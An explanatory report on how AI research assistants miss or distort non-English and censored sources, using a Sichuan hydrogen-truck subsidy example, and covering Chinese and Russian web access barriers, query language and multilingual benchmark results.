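# Coverage bias when AI research assistants search non-English and censored information

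## How an AI research assistant finds sources and where it can lose them

An AI research assistant searches for sources, reads them and answers with citations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all offer one. Coverage bias occurs when an assistant misses or misuses some kinds of source more often than others. It is most concerning for countries such as China and Russia, where much of the relevant material is in a language the user may not read, is on services that outsiders cannot fully search, or has passed through a censor. Readers see only the sources the assistant used, so missing ones are hard to notice.

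### One request, step by step

Suppose an analyst asks in English for a report on Sichuan province's subsidies for hydrogen trucks and wants to know whether companies have received the money. The relevant sources might include the provincial government's notice, the rules cities issued under it, local newspaper articles, company filings, truck operators' complaints on social media, and a few English summaries.

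The assistant begins with a plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the analyst can edit the plan before the search starts, limit the search to chosen websites, or add files. The assistant then breaks the request into smaller queries. Some products run these queries on several copies of the model at once. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, one agent plans and others search in parallel, according to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

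*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the rest of the process to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a short ranked list of titles, addresses and text snippets. A fetch opens one address and returns the page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops and writes. It will normally not open the city rules if they never appear in a list, and it may miss the clause about payment if it reads only the snippet. *OpenResearcher* (2026) adds a tool that finds exact strings of text in an open page, so the agent need not scan a long document for one passage. This helps with the Sichuan notice only if the agent looks for the Chinese word for "subsidy".

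Yu and colleagues also logged where agents go wrong. MiroThinker-30B, an openly available model, took 6,170 steps on 100 hard questions about the Chinese-language web, and 437 of them (about 7%) ran into a CAPTCHA or another block against automated visitors. Such blocks were no less frequent on the English counterpart of the test, at about 8% of steps. But the log covers only pages that the agent tried to open, not pages that never came up in its results. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped before collecting enough evidence on 38 of the 100 Chinese questions, compared with 20 of the English ones.

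An assistant can also lose sources while writing the report. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which reader agents extract information from the documents, an aggregator condenses the extracts into short reports, and a writer composes the final text from those reports. The writer would see a sentence from the Sichuan notice only if both a reader agent and the aggregator kept it. Yu and colleagues examined 100 finished reports from each of two other systems and found that 10 from one and 23 from the other overlooked a conflict between sources or relied too heavily on one source.

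The Sichuan request calls for a deep research agent, which runs many searches in sequence and writes a long report. The definition of the task in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contrasts this kind of agent with a chatbot that runs one search and answers from whatever it returns. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading and updating. The loop gives the agent a chance to recover from a poor start. For example, an English news item might name the provincial department that runs the scheme, and the agent can then search for that department's own documents in Chinese.

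The same loop can also reinforce a poor start. An agent that opens one favourable document early may then run similar queries, open more favourable documents and stop before finding any contrary evidence. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the order of results matters. They took 200 questions from systematic reviews, covering 3,169 studies in total, and scored each study from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). Two models then searched the same studies with either the supporting or the opposing ones listed first. On average, changing only the order moved the mean score of the studies the models opened by 0.24.

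### Crawlers, indexes, retrievers and training data

A search engine answers a query from a copy of the web that it made earlier. A program called a crawler makes this copy by visiting pages and following their links. No central register of web pages exists, as Google explains in its guide for website owners, so a crawler learns of a page from a link, an earlier visit or a list that the site's owner submits. It may still fail to fetch the page because the owner forbids crawling or the page requires a login. Much of what truck operators in Sichuan write may therefore be out of reach on walled platforms, which are services that outside crawlers cannot fully read because of logins, apps or blocking.

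The index is the database where the engine stores what it has crawled and analysed. Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of pages, but it does not promise to index every page it processes. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so a local newspaper's reprint of the provincial notice may be crawled and still not appear in the results.

A retriever compares a query with the indexed documents and returns a ranked list of the best matches. The ranking depends only partly on relevance to the words of the query. Google says the user's location and language are among hundreds of factors, so an analyst in Washington and one in Chengdu could type the same query and get different lists.

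Training data is the text a language model learned from before its release. The model can state what it learned from that text without running a search. Companies collect training data separately from the material they use for search. OpenAI runs one crawler for ChatGPT's search results and another for training, and a site can allow either and block the other. A third program visits pages live when needed to answer a user's question. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists the same three-way division at Anthropic. A Sichuan newspaper could therefore be in a model's training data but absent from its search results, or the reverse.

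One way to tell the two apart is to switch search off. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News articles in six languages and put them to commercial chatbots for two weeks. The models in this comparison answered 89–97% correctly with search on and 51–61% with it off. Guessing at random among the five options would give 20%. Retrieval therefore accounts for much of the accuracy on fresh news, though a model can infer a fair amount without it. Training data could contribute more to answers about a provincial policy that is several years old.

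### Coverage, omission and distortion

Coverage is the share of all existing relevant sources that reach the assistant's answer. An omission is a relevant source missing from the answer. A distortion is a slant or error in the answer caused by which sources the assistant found or how it used them.

An assistant can miss sources without losing information. If ten newspapers reprint the Sichuan notice word for word, an assistant needs to find only one of them. In the BBC test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other outlets carried the same facts. Missing a source can cause errors when the substitute differs from the original. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%. Models that retrieved the English reports read them correctly and answered with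 the English figure. Of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, 71.5% came from failing to retrieve relevant content or from retrieving a related source with different details, while only 3.3% came from misreading the right source.

An agent's report can reach a wrong conclusion even if every sentence matches its source. Suppose the agent finds the provincial notice and three official press releases, all of which say the scheme is running well, but misses the complaints about unpaid subsidies. It may then conclude that the scheme is running well, and checking the citations might not reveal the error.

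Xiao and colleagues show that if a share ρ of the documents is inaccessible, the true average of all the documents, on their scale from −1 to 1, can lie anywhere in a band 2ρ wide. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the documents on the Sichuan scheme are inaccessible and that the accessible ones average 0.5, which is fairly favourable. If the missing documents were all as negative as possible, the overall average would be 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1. If they were all as positive as possible, it would be 0.7, so even a careful reading of the accessible documents cannot settle whether the evidence as a whole is favourable.

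### How losses compound

To reach the answer, a source normally has to pass four stages. A crawler must have reached it and put it in the index. The assistant must search for it in a suitable language. The retriever must rank it high enough for the assistant to open it. Finally, the assistant must use and cite it. Coverage is the product of the four probabilities:

coverage = P(indexed) × P(searched for | indexed) × P(opened | searched for) × P(cited | opened)

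The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability applies only to the sources that passed the earlier stages, so the formula holds even when the stages depend on one another. The invented figures below show the arithmetic for a subject with 100 relevant sources in Chinese and 100 in English.

| Stage | Chinese: chance of passing | Chinese: sources left | English: chance of passing | English: sources left |
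|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached and indexed | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Searched for in a suitable language | 0.7 | 42 | 0.95 | 86 |
| Ranked high enough to be opened | 0.6 | 25 | 0.7 | 60 |
| Used and cited | 0.8 | 20 | 0.8 | 48 |

Each stage loses at most 40% of the Chinese sources that enter it, but only about 20% of them reach the answer (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20). Even a perfect index would raise coverage of the Chinese sources only to about 34%, because the other stages would still lose some. An assistant that cited 20 sources in each language would have poor coverage but no language bias. Chinese sources make up half of the literature, but the assistant in the table cites 20 of them and 48 in English, so they make up only 29% of its citations. This happens even though the assistant treats the two languages identically once it has opened a page.

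The formula extends a simpler one from *DeepResearch-Slice* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which the chance of a correct answer is the chance of retrieving the evidence times the chance of using it once retrieved. The researchers then gave the models the right evidence directly, which fixed the chance of retrieval at 1. Accuracy still fell as they added more irrelevant text around the evidence.

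Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, measured a similar funnel on real searches. They gave agents 476 open problems from computer science and checked whether the agents found the earlier papers on which a later solution built. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the papers that came up in searches by the best agent, Claude Opus 5, would have allowed a score of 0.480. The papers it submitted would have allowed 0.386, and its ranking of them reduced the final score to 0.284. These scores weight papers by importance, so they are not simple shares of sources, but they multiply in the same way. The agent kept 80% of the available score when it selected papers and 74% of the remainder when it ranked them.

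For all six models, the largest loss was of papers that never appeared in any search result. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best of the six at ordering the papers it submitted, but it finished fifth because its searches found so little. Searching more was not enough by itself to solve this. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 35 calls per problem, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 5, and scored about half as much. The experiment cannot show why a paper failed to appear, because a gap in the index, a badly worded query and a low rank look the same in these logs. For foreign-language sources, each of these problems would need a different fix.

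### Biased compared with what?

A verdict of bias depends on a standard of comparison, and researchers use at least three.

The strictest measure of coverage compares the sources found with all relevant sources. Nobody has a complete list for the open web, so researchers must either estimate the total or fix a pool of documents in advance, as Xiao and colleagues do. A fixed pool allows exact measurement, but the result holds only for that pool.

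AI research assistants can also be compared with a specialist who reads the language. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, turned 132 expert-written articles into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria and checked how many of them AI-generated reports met. The best system, OpenAI's deep research agent, recalled 40% of the information the experts had included. *TaxoBench* (2026) counts papers instead of facts. The best agent found 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and newer agents found at most 25%. The difference between the two benchmarks' results is probably due in part to what they count, because one fact may appear in many papers and an agent needs only one of them.

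Li and colleagues found almost no penalty for Chinese. Averaged over the systems, tasks in Chinese scored 40.3% and tasks in English 38.4%. These scores do not show that the systems cover Chinese sources well. The experts who built the test based its information criteria only on publicly accessible data, so a system loses no points for missing a source that only a logged-in reader in China could open. The test also gives no credit for a true and relevant fact that the experts left out.

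The third standard, an ordinary search engine, is the easiest to meet. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first page of ordinary results listed 10.3. Yet 37% of all the websites in the study appeared only in the AI tools' combined answers and not on the first page of Google or Bing. The queries came largely from trending topics in the United States, so the results may not carry over to questions about Sichuan.

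The same report can score differently on each of the three standards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 relevant sources exist on the truck subsidies. The assistant cites 20 of them, a specialist would have found 50, and the first page of a search engine shows 8. The assistant has missed 80% of the literature, but it has found 40% as many sources as the specialist would have and 2.5 times as many as the search engine's first page shows.

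An assistant that relies on a search engine's index shares that engine's gaps. If the index lacks the truck operators' complaints, both will miss them, and comparing the two will show no bias. A specialist with an account on the right platform would find the complaints and reveal the gap. But a specialist who works from Chinese official documents may overlook a foreign company's filing that the assistant finds in seconds, and neither will find a post that a censor deleted before anyone copied it.

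The right standard for judging an assistant depends on the decision at hand. For an analyst who would otherwise search Google, Google is a fair benchmark. A ministry considering replacing its China desk with an assistant should compare the assistant with the people at that desk.

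## What crawlers and search indexes can reach in China, Russia and other closed systems

Comparing an assistant with a China desk requires knowing what the desk's analysts can read. Some Chinese documents are closed to everyone abroad, so an assistant that misses them does no worse than a specialist in Washington. Other material is open to anyone with the right account or subscription, and some is on ordinary web pages that search engines have indexed poorly or not at all. A specialist could find those sources, so an assistant that misses them has failed.

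An assistant can reach a page through an index that a crawler built earlier or by fetching the page live. Some barriers block both routes, and others mainly block one.

| Barrier | Effect on the crawler | Effect on the live fetch | Who abroad can still read the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or login | Stops it | Stops it | People who can open an account |
| robots.txt rule | Stops crawlers that obey the rule | Often none | Anyone with a browser |
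| Bot-blocking | Often stops it | Often stops it | Anyone with a browser |
| Blocking of foreign addresses | Stops it | Stops it | People who connect through the country itself |
| Deletion | Stops it, unless it came before the deletion | Stops it | People with a saved copy |
| Closed database | Stops it | Stops it | Subscribers, if the database still accepts foreign ones |

### Apps, logins and crawler rules

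Much Chinese writing appears in apps, many of which are hard to get abroad. Brussee and von Carnap (2024) looked for China's 58 most popular apps in German app stores for *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, a report for the Berlin think tank MERICS. Apple's store had 30, and only 17 were in both Apple's and Google's stores. The second figure understates access, because China bans Google and many developers never make a version for Google's store.

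After installing the app, a user still has to register an account. China has required platforms to tie accounts to real identities since 2012, usually through a phone number, and its internet regulator began enforcing the rule more strictly in 2021. In early 2024 Weibo, a microblogging service, accepted new users from 36 countries, while the video app Douyin accepted none from outside China. Bellingcat's *The Challenges of Conducting Open Source Research on China* (2023) explains that a Chinese number is hard to get from abroad because the buyer must link the SIM card to a real identity. Crawlers and live fetchers normally have no account. An agent that works through the user's logged-in browser could read what the user can read, if the platform tolerates it.

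A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Baidu Baike, a Wikipedia-style encyclopedia with nearly 30 million entries, used one to block Google's and Bing's crawlers on 8 August 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu blocks Google, Bing from scraping content*. The rule does not affect people using a browser. An assistant might also be able to fetch an entry, since some companies do not apply robots.txt rules to pages a user requests. But it would first need the address, which it can no longer count on Google or Bing to supply.

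Sites can also block visitors that behave like programs, typically with a CAPTCHA or an error page. Using a Chinese company's servers does not solve this. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) describes agents on Tencent's cloud that made 2,818 attempts to reach a map service owned by Alibaba, but often failed or got anti-bot pages.

### WeChat official accounts

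Most Chinese people use WeChat, an app owned by Tencent, to send messages and follow the news. Organisations and writers publish articles through its official accounts, and subscribers receive them in the app, much like newsletters. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* lists government bodies, public services, state-run and independent media, and companies among the publishers. For example, a research institute under China's industry ministry posts summaries of its reports and official readouts from conferences. Alibaba's research arm posted the official transcript of a speech by the company's chief executive in September 2025.

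ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, relies on WeChat for much of its coverage. It is less clear how much material appears first or only on WeChat. A developer called Mario writes in *WeChat Public Account Search for AI Agents* that many thoughtful articles appear there first and may never reach English-language sites, but his post advertises a search tool. In the Sichuan example, a city transport bureau might announce its subsidy payments on both its website and its official WeChat account. If the website blocks foreign visitors, the WeChat version could be the only one an analyst abroad can open.

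Outside search engines have had little access to articles from WeChat official accounts. BloombergQuint's *Tencent Blames WeChat Access for Search Engines on Loophole* reported in October 2021 that people could previously find them only through the app's own search or on Sogou, a smaller search engine that Tencent controls. That month, some of the articles began to appear on Google and Bing. In a statement carried by NDTV, Tencent blamed loopholes in the official accounts' robots rules and said it had closed them. The articles were still missing from Baidu, even though it is China's leading search engine.

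This episode suggests that a crawler rule, not a login, kept search engines out. Google and Bing could index the articles without WeChat accounts once the rule lapsed. A reader with the link can usually open an article in a browser, and an assistant sometimes can too, but the assistant's main difficulty is finding the link. A specialist with the app can search for articles by keyword, so WeChat articles are mostly a tool-specific loss.

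Even the specialist's search has gaps. According to the marketing agency The Egg, operators can exclude their official accounts from WeChat's search. NATO StratCom COE's *A look into WeChat* found that users of Weixin, the app's mainland version, cannot see official accounts registered with foreign numbers. Users of the international version can see accounts registered with either foreign or mainland numbers, which gives the analyst abroad an advantage here. Getting an account may be harder than searching, since in early 2024 a new user had to name two existing users who would vouch for the registration.

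WeChat has since opened up a little to AI, but not to foreign crawlers. Chang (2026) reported in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that in June 2026 Tencent was preparing to let WeChat take commands from the assistants on phones made by Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies. This would not by itself open WeChat's archive of articles to search. Mario's tool offers agents abroad a way to search WeChat, but his post gives no figures on how much of WeChat's content the tool finds.

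### Weibo, Douyin, Xiaohongshu and Zhihu

Weibo is more open than WeChat in one respect, because Baidu indexes some Weibo pages, according to Dragon Metrics' *Social Media Guide for Baidu SEO*, a marketing guide. This doesn't help an assistant that searches only Google or Bing. Douyin is harder to reach, because its registration rules exclude most people abroad and a crawler that reads text would get little from an untranscribed video.

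Xiaohongshu, also known as Rednote, is a lifestyle app that has become popular with academics and technology workers. ChinaTalk recommends searching it for offhand remarks and rumours from anonymous insiders, which it considers valuable but unreliable. These remarks and rumours often appear in comment threads, which a crawler can read only if the site displays them without a login. Engineers from Moonshot AI discussed the company's Kimi model on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and ChinaTalk relied heavily on their comments for an article. An assistant that found only the company's announcement would miss the engineers' account.

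### Chinese government websites

Researchers have measured access to government websites more thoroughly than access to social media. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tried in November 2025 to load all 13,508 official Chinese government sites through home internet connections in 14 countries and territories. Each site got three attempts of up to 15 seconds. From Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites loaded, compared with 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. Everywhere else, fewer than half loaded, from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa.

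Most of the failures do not look deliberate. Between 38% and 40% of requests from outside the mainland timed out. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It entered China quickly, then bounced between Guangdong, Beijing and Shanxi and never reached the server. Time-outs were most common for inland sites far from China's main internet gateways. They were not especially common in Xinjiang or Tibet, where a government trying to hide information would have had more reason to cause them.

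In explicit blocking, or geo-blocking, the server most often checks the visitor's IP address, which reveals the approximate location, and replies "403 Forbidden" to foreign visitors. Other sites interfere with the domain name system, the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address, so that only directory servers in China can look up the site. The city of Shaoyang in Hunan uses a less obvious method, in which its delivery network sends foreign visitors to servers in Europe that return an error, while visitors in China get the page.

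Brussee counted 1,125 sites (8.3%) that explicitly blocked requests from the United States. Sites that timed out may have blocks too, because those requests failed before a block could appear. Brussee assumed that 5.6% of the timed-out sites also refuse foreigners, which brings the total to 10.5%. This is probably a little low, because about 9.6% of the sites that a request did reach refused it. Applying that rate to the timed-out sites would bring the total to about 12%.

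Local officials have more reason to block website visitors from abroad than to admit them. Central government inspectors automatically fail a website that leaks state secrets or causes a public scandal. They also fail one that loads too slowly too often, but nothing requires them to test it from abroad. No public document orders officials to geo-block, so Brussee treats the evidence linking geo-blocking to these security rules as circumstantial.

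The websites of lower levels of government are harder to reach than those of higher ones. In the Sichuan example, the cities' rules, which may contain the details about payment, are therefore more likely to be out of reach than the provincial notice. In the earlier MERICS study, 11% of the Sichuan government sites sampled explicitly blocked a German address. Across China, 74% of the 517 heavily used government sites in that study opened from abroad, compared with 90.7% of popular commercial ones. The share was under half in the newer study, but that study added thousands of small local sites, so the drop does not show that access worsened.

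An assistant would probably have no better access than Brussee's home connections, since companies usually fetch pages from data centres, which websites are more likely to treat as suspicious. Yu and colleagues logged a low rate of blocks, but this does not contradict the point, because a search engine is unlikely to list a site that its crawler could never load.

A specialist abroad faces the same blocks. Connecting through a server in mainland China would avoid many of them, but most established VPN services, which route a user's traffic through another country, no longer have servers there. Most of these losses are therefore not the tool's fault, but a search company could reduce them by crawling from Hong Kong, where it could load about a third more of the sites than from the United States or Europe.

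The rules also change, sometimes within days. Anhui province has blocked foreign addresses consistently since October 2022. Jiangxi blocked them on all provincial-level sites in early 2025 but had lifted the block by November. China's legislature blocked them for three days in May 2024. California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall* reported in 2026 that the websites of three national ministries, including the housing ministry, were blocking overseas visitors. If so, blocking has spread among national sites, which Brussee found easier to reach.

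A partial block can mislead an assistant more than a complete one. Since September 2023, China's Supreme People's Court has blocked foreign visitors from the Chinese version of its website but not the English version. The journalists' network GIJN warns that English versions of Chinese government sites often leave out critical details. An assistant can still cite the English version and may give no sign that anything is missing.

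### Deleted posts and withdrawn records

Chinese platforms increasingly block posts before anyone can read them, so crawlers cannot copy them. When a censor instead deletes a post a day later, a crawler may already have copied it. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted automated filters as the volume of posts outgrew human reviewers. In September 2025, a live broadcast caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user joked about it to a colleague, who never received the message. A crawler would not have seen a private message anyway, but the platforms filter public posts in a similar way.

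Censors can also leave a page online and hide it from search. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) examined eight search platforms that work in China, including Baidu, Sogou, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. It found more than 60,000 rules that removed some or all of the results for particular searches. An assistant that adds Baidu to its search engines would find more Chinese pages, but Baidu's rules would filter the results.

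Sometimes a page is available only in altered form in one language. The business outlet 36Kr published an abridged Chinese translation of a ChinaTalk article about AI companions. The translation left out a section on why the government regulates them, including its concern about low birth rates. The article's author, Zilan Qian, suspected that 36Kr cut the section both because of censorship and to shorten the text. An assistant that found only the Chinese version could not tell that the section was missing.

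Most dead links have more ordinary causes than censorship. Brussee and von Carnap collected 3,863 links to Chinese policy documents published in 2021 and tested them in July 2023. They found that 78% still worked. For 20% of the links, the whole website was inaccessible or had changed its structure, and some of those documents may have survived at another address. For the remaining 2%, the website worked but the document was gone. Platforms also delete content for commercial or technical reasons. In April 2026, DoNews' *微信AI* reported that WeChat was removing official-account articles in bulk under new rules against automated writing.

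Some government documents never go online, so neither an AI assistant nor a specialist abroad can search for them. China numbers its policy documents, so a gap in the sequence shows that one is missing. Brussee and von Carnap used these gaps to estimate that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. Publication also declined in four of the six provinces they studied, including Sichuan. Chinese courts released 63% fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020.

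Access to databases is more mixed, because it often depends on who the user is. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to a summary by investingLive. For the Sichuan request, company registrations and procurement documents might show which companies supplied the trucks. The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha shut out foreign users. A rival, Aiqicha, still displayed a notice in November 2025 that it did not support access from outside mainland China.

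Such rules can reverse quickly, as they did for CNKI, an academic database with the full text of more than 8,500 journals. Many scholars came to depend on it when the pandemic stopped them from travelling to China, as Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* recounts. In April 2023 the California Digital Library, which serves the University of California, announced the suspension of some CNKI resources because of a Chinese government audit. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) reports that access was back by April 2024. Scholars with a subscription can again read articles that an assistant without one cannot, so the gap is now a limitation of the assistant.

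Researchers can get around some closures. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) describes people who connected through Chinese IP addresses or bought records on the shopping site Taobao. These workarounds require good Chinese and some tolerance for risk. Brussee and von Carnap warn that China's amended anti-espionage law appears to target them. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with open sources, and *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) describes journalists who struggle to get visas and researchers who have faced police investigations.

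Messingschlager calls this "post-access": scholars can still get material, but the authorities can withdraw permission at any time. He argues that politically sensitive material is more likely to disappear, so the gaps are not random. In the earlier example of the inaccessible documents on the Sichuan scheme, censors have more reason to remove complaints than praise, so the true average is more likely to lie in the lower part of the possible range than if documents had gone missing by chance.

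### Russia

On the available measurements, Russia has blocked foreign visitors to government sites more aggressively than China. In *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022*, Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2023) tested about 540 Russian government domains in spring 2022 from 4 connections in Russia and 15 elsewhere. 25% of the domains blocked every country tested outside Russia, and another 21% could be reached only from Russia and Kazakhstan. Most of this blocking began after the invasion. Some sites may have reopened in the more than four years since the tests. Brussee says the blocks were put in place to defend against attacks that flood a server with traffic. That would make them easier to lift than blocks imposed for secrecy.

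The Russian government also blocks people in Russia from reading foreign and independent sites. It blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter within weeks of invading Ukraine and later restricted VPN services and some features of messaging apps, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026). OONI's *Censorship Chronicles*, based on network tests inside the country, lists the BBC and the independent Russian outlet Meduza among the blocked news sites. These measures do not stop crawlers outside Russia, so an assistant abroad may find it easier to read Meduza than a Russian ministry's website.

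Telegram and the social network VK host much of Russia's public discussion. Public Telegram channels usually have a web version that anyone can read, and VK shows some pages without a login, but private channels and closed groups admit only members. Even a public post appears in search results only if the search engine has indexed it. Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, has its own index and may list Russian pages that Google lacks, but Russian law requires it to leave out sites that the authorities have banned.

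Some Western sites also block visitors from Russia and China. Ramesh and colleagues found 444 foreign websites that refused Russian users, and Brussee cites a 2020 study in which US government and military sites refused visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong. An assistant that fetched pages from Moscow or Shanghai would therefore miss some foreign sites.

### How much of each language gets indexed

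Even open pages may never enter an index. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, estimates that Chinese accounts for 19% of all web pages but only 2.8% of those on the million most visited sites. By comparison, English makes up about 20% of all pages and 22% of those on the popular sites, and Russian makes up just under 4% of both. OBDILCI attributes part of the difference for Chinese to the popularity ranking, whose data sources favour European languages. A crawler that used similar data to choose which sites to visit would also under-represent Chinese.

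Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a large archive of web pages, gives a rough idea of what a crawler based outside China and Russia collects. Russia's .ru domain supplied 4.56% of its pages in 2026, more than any other country's domain, which suggests that Russia's blocks on government sites have left most of the Russian web within reach of foreign crawlers. China's .cn is not among the 16 most common domains, but this understates the amount of Chinese material because many Chinese companies use .com addresses.

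Coverage also depends heavily on which pages a crawler visits. The share of .ru pages in Common Crawl's archive rose from 0.11% in 2015 to 5.30% in 2017. The Russian web cannot have grown nearly fiftyfold relative to the rest in two years, so most of the change must come from Common Crawl's choice of pages. A commercial search engine could likewise collect far more Chinese pages if its owner decided to.

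Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex do not publish lists of the pages they index, so outsiders can compare their indexes only by running searches. If an assistant can open a page from its address but never finds it by searching, the page is accessible. The engine may have failed to index it or ranked it too low, or the assistant may have searched in the wrong language.

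## Which language the assistant searches in

An assistant may miss an open, indexed page because it searched in the wrong language. The user chooses the language of the question, but the assistant can write its searches in any language it knows.

### From one question to a few searches

Google's *AI features and your website* describes query fan-out as issuing several related searches, across subtopics and data sources, to answer one question. ChatGPT works similarly. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which includes a name the researcher never typed.

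Most answers rest on only a few such searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When an assistant searched, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. Almost all the queries were shorter than 10 to 15 words, while nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20.

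If all of these queries are in English, a document in Chinese is unlikely to appear. Amani and colleagues also found that later queries include new words from earlier results. This can help if an early result gives the Chinese name of a policy. But if the early results are English articles that give only a translation, the later queries will probably be in English too.

### What an English query misses

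Chinese official language is full of set phrases with no standard English equivalent. China's national programme for fuel-cell vehicles, launched in 2020, follows a principle called 以奖代补 (*yi jiang dai bu*), roughly "rewards in place of subsidies". The government pays once cities have met their targets, instead of subsidising each purchase. Suppose the Sichuan notice uses this phrase and, as officials usually do, writes "fuel-cell vehicles" where a journalist would write "hydrogen trucks". A search engine that matches words would then return very different results for the following queries.

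| Query | Meaning | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sichuan hydrogen truck subsidies | | English news and summaries |
| Sichuan "rewards in lieu of subsidies" | | Only translations that happen to use this wording |
| 四川 氢能卡车 补贴 | Sichuan, hydrogen truck, subsidy | Chinese news, but probably not the notice |
| 四川 燃料电池汽车 以奖代补 | Sichuan, fuel-cell vehicle, rewards in place of subsidies | The notice and the cities' rules, if the engine has indexed them |

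The third query is in the right language but shares only the word "Sichuan" with the notice. Even an agent that had opened the notice could miss the relevant clause if it searched the page for 补贴, the everyday word for "subsidy", because those two characters do not appear together in the official phrase. Adding 拨付, the word officials use for disbursing funds, would help the agent find out whether the companies have received the money. Search engines that compare meanings can match some of these different wordings, though less reliably across languages.

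Names cause similar problems. The Russian surname Щербаков appears in English as Shcherbakov, Scherbakov and several other spellings, and a search for one may miss pages that use another. The English spelling "Li Wei", by contrast, could stand for the Chinese names 李伟, 李薇 or many others, so an English query mixes up people whom a Chinese query would keep apart.

Sometimes an agent must learn a name in one language before it can search in another. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is the administrative centre of Vyatlag, a Soviet labour camp. A search in Latvian found the camp's name, but the centre's modern name, Lesnoy, appeared only after a further search in Russian.

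### The same words from a different place

A user who asks in Russian won't necessarily get the results a reader in Moscow would, because search engines also adjust results to the user's location. OpenAI says ChatGPT may pass the user's general location to the outside search providers it uses.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, varied language and location separately, asking ChatGPT six times per combination to recommend accounting software for freelancers. From an Estonian connection, questions in Estonian always brought up Estonian products and questions in English never did. Questions in Russian brought up an Estonian product in four of six runs and never a Russian one. Asking in Turkish from Berlin mostly produced German products, described in Turkish. Language thus affected whether ChatGPT looked for local products, and location affected which country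 it treated as local.

The experiment is small, and Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company in this business. The effect also disappeared for project management software, where ChatGPT named no domestic product in any language. Because these answers came without citations, he could not tell whether the difference arose in the search or in the model.

### The BBC news study

The largest test of how well assistants handle current news in different languages is the BBC study by Suzgun and colleagues. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they drew 25 questions a day from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and Afrique, which publishes in French. Local journalists write the stories in their own languages rather than translating them from English. The researchers asked six chatbots all 2,100 questions in the language of the article and collected 12,600 answers.

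Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 91.3% in English, 90.0% in Turkish, 89.9% in Russian, 89.2% in Arabic and 88.9% in French.

| Chatbot | English | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 86.9% | 75.4% |
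| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 68.3% | 54.6% |

The multiple-choice format inflates all the chatbots' scores. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, although the chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers attribute most of the gap to search, which often returned English sources instead of Hindi ones, as in the mariner example. A similar error occurred in Arabic. BBC Arabic reported that floods had forced about 180,000 people out of the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, but GPT-5 found a Ukrainian news agency and an English-language site that put the number at 50,000, and it answered wrongly.

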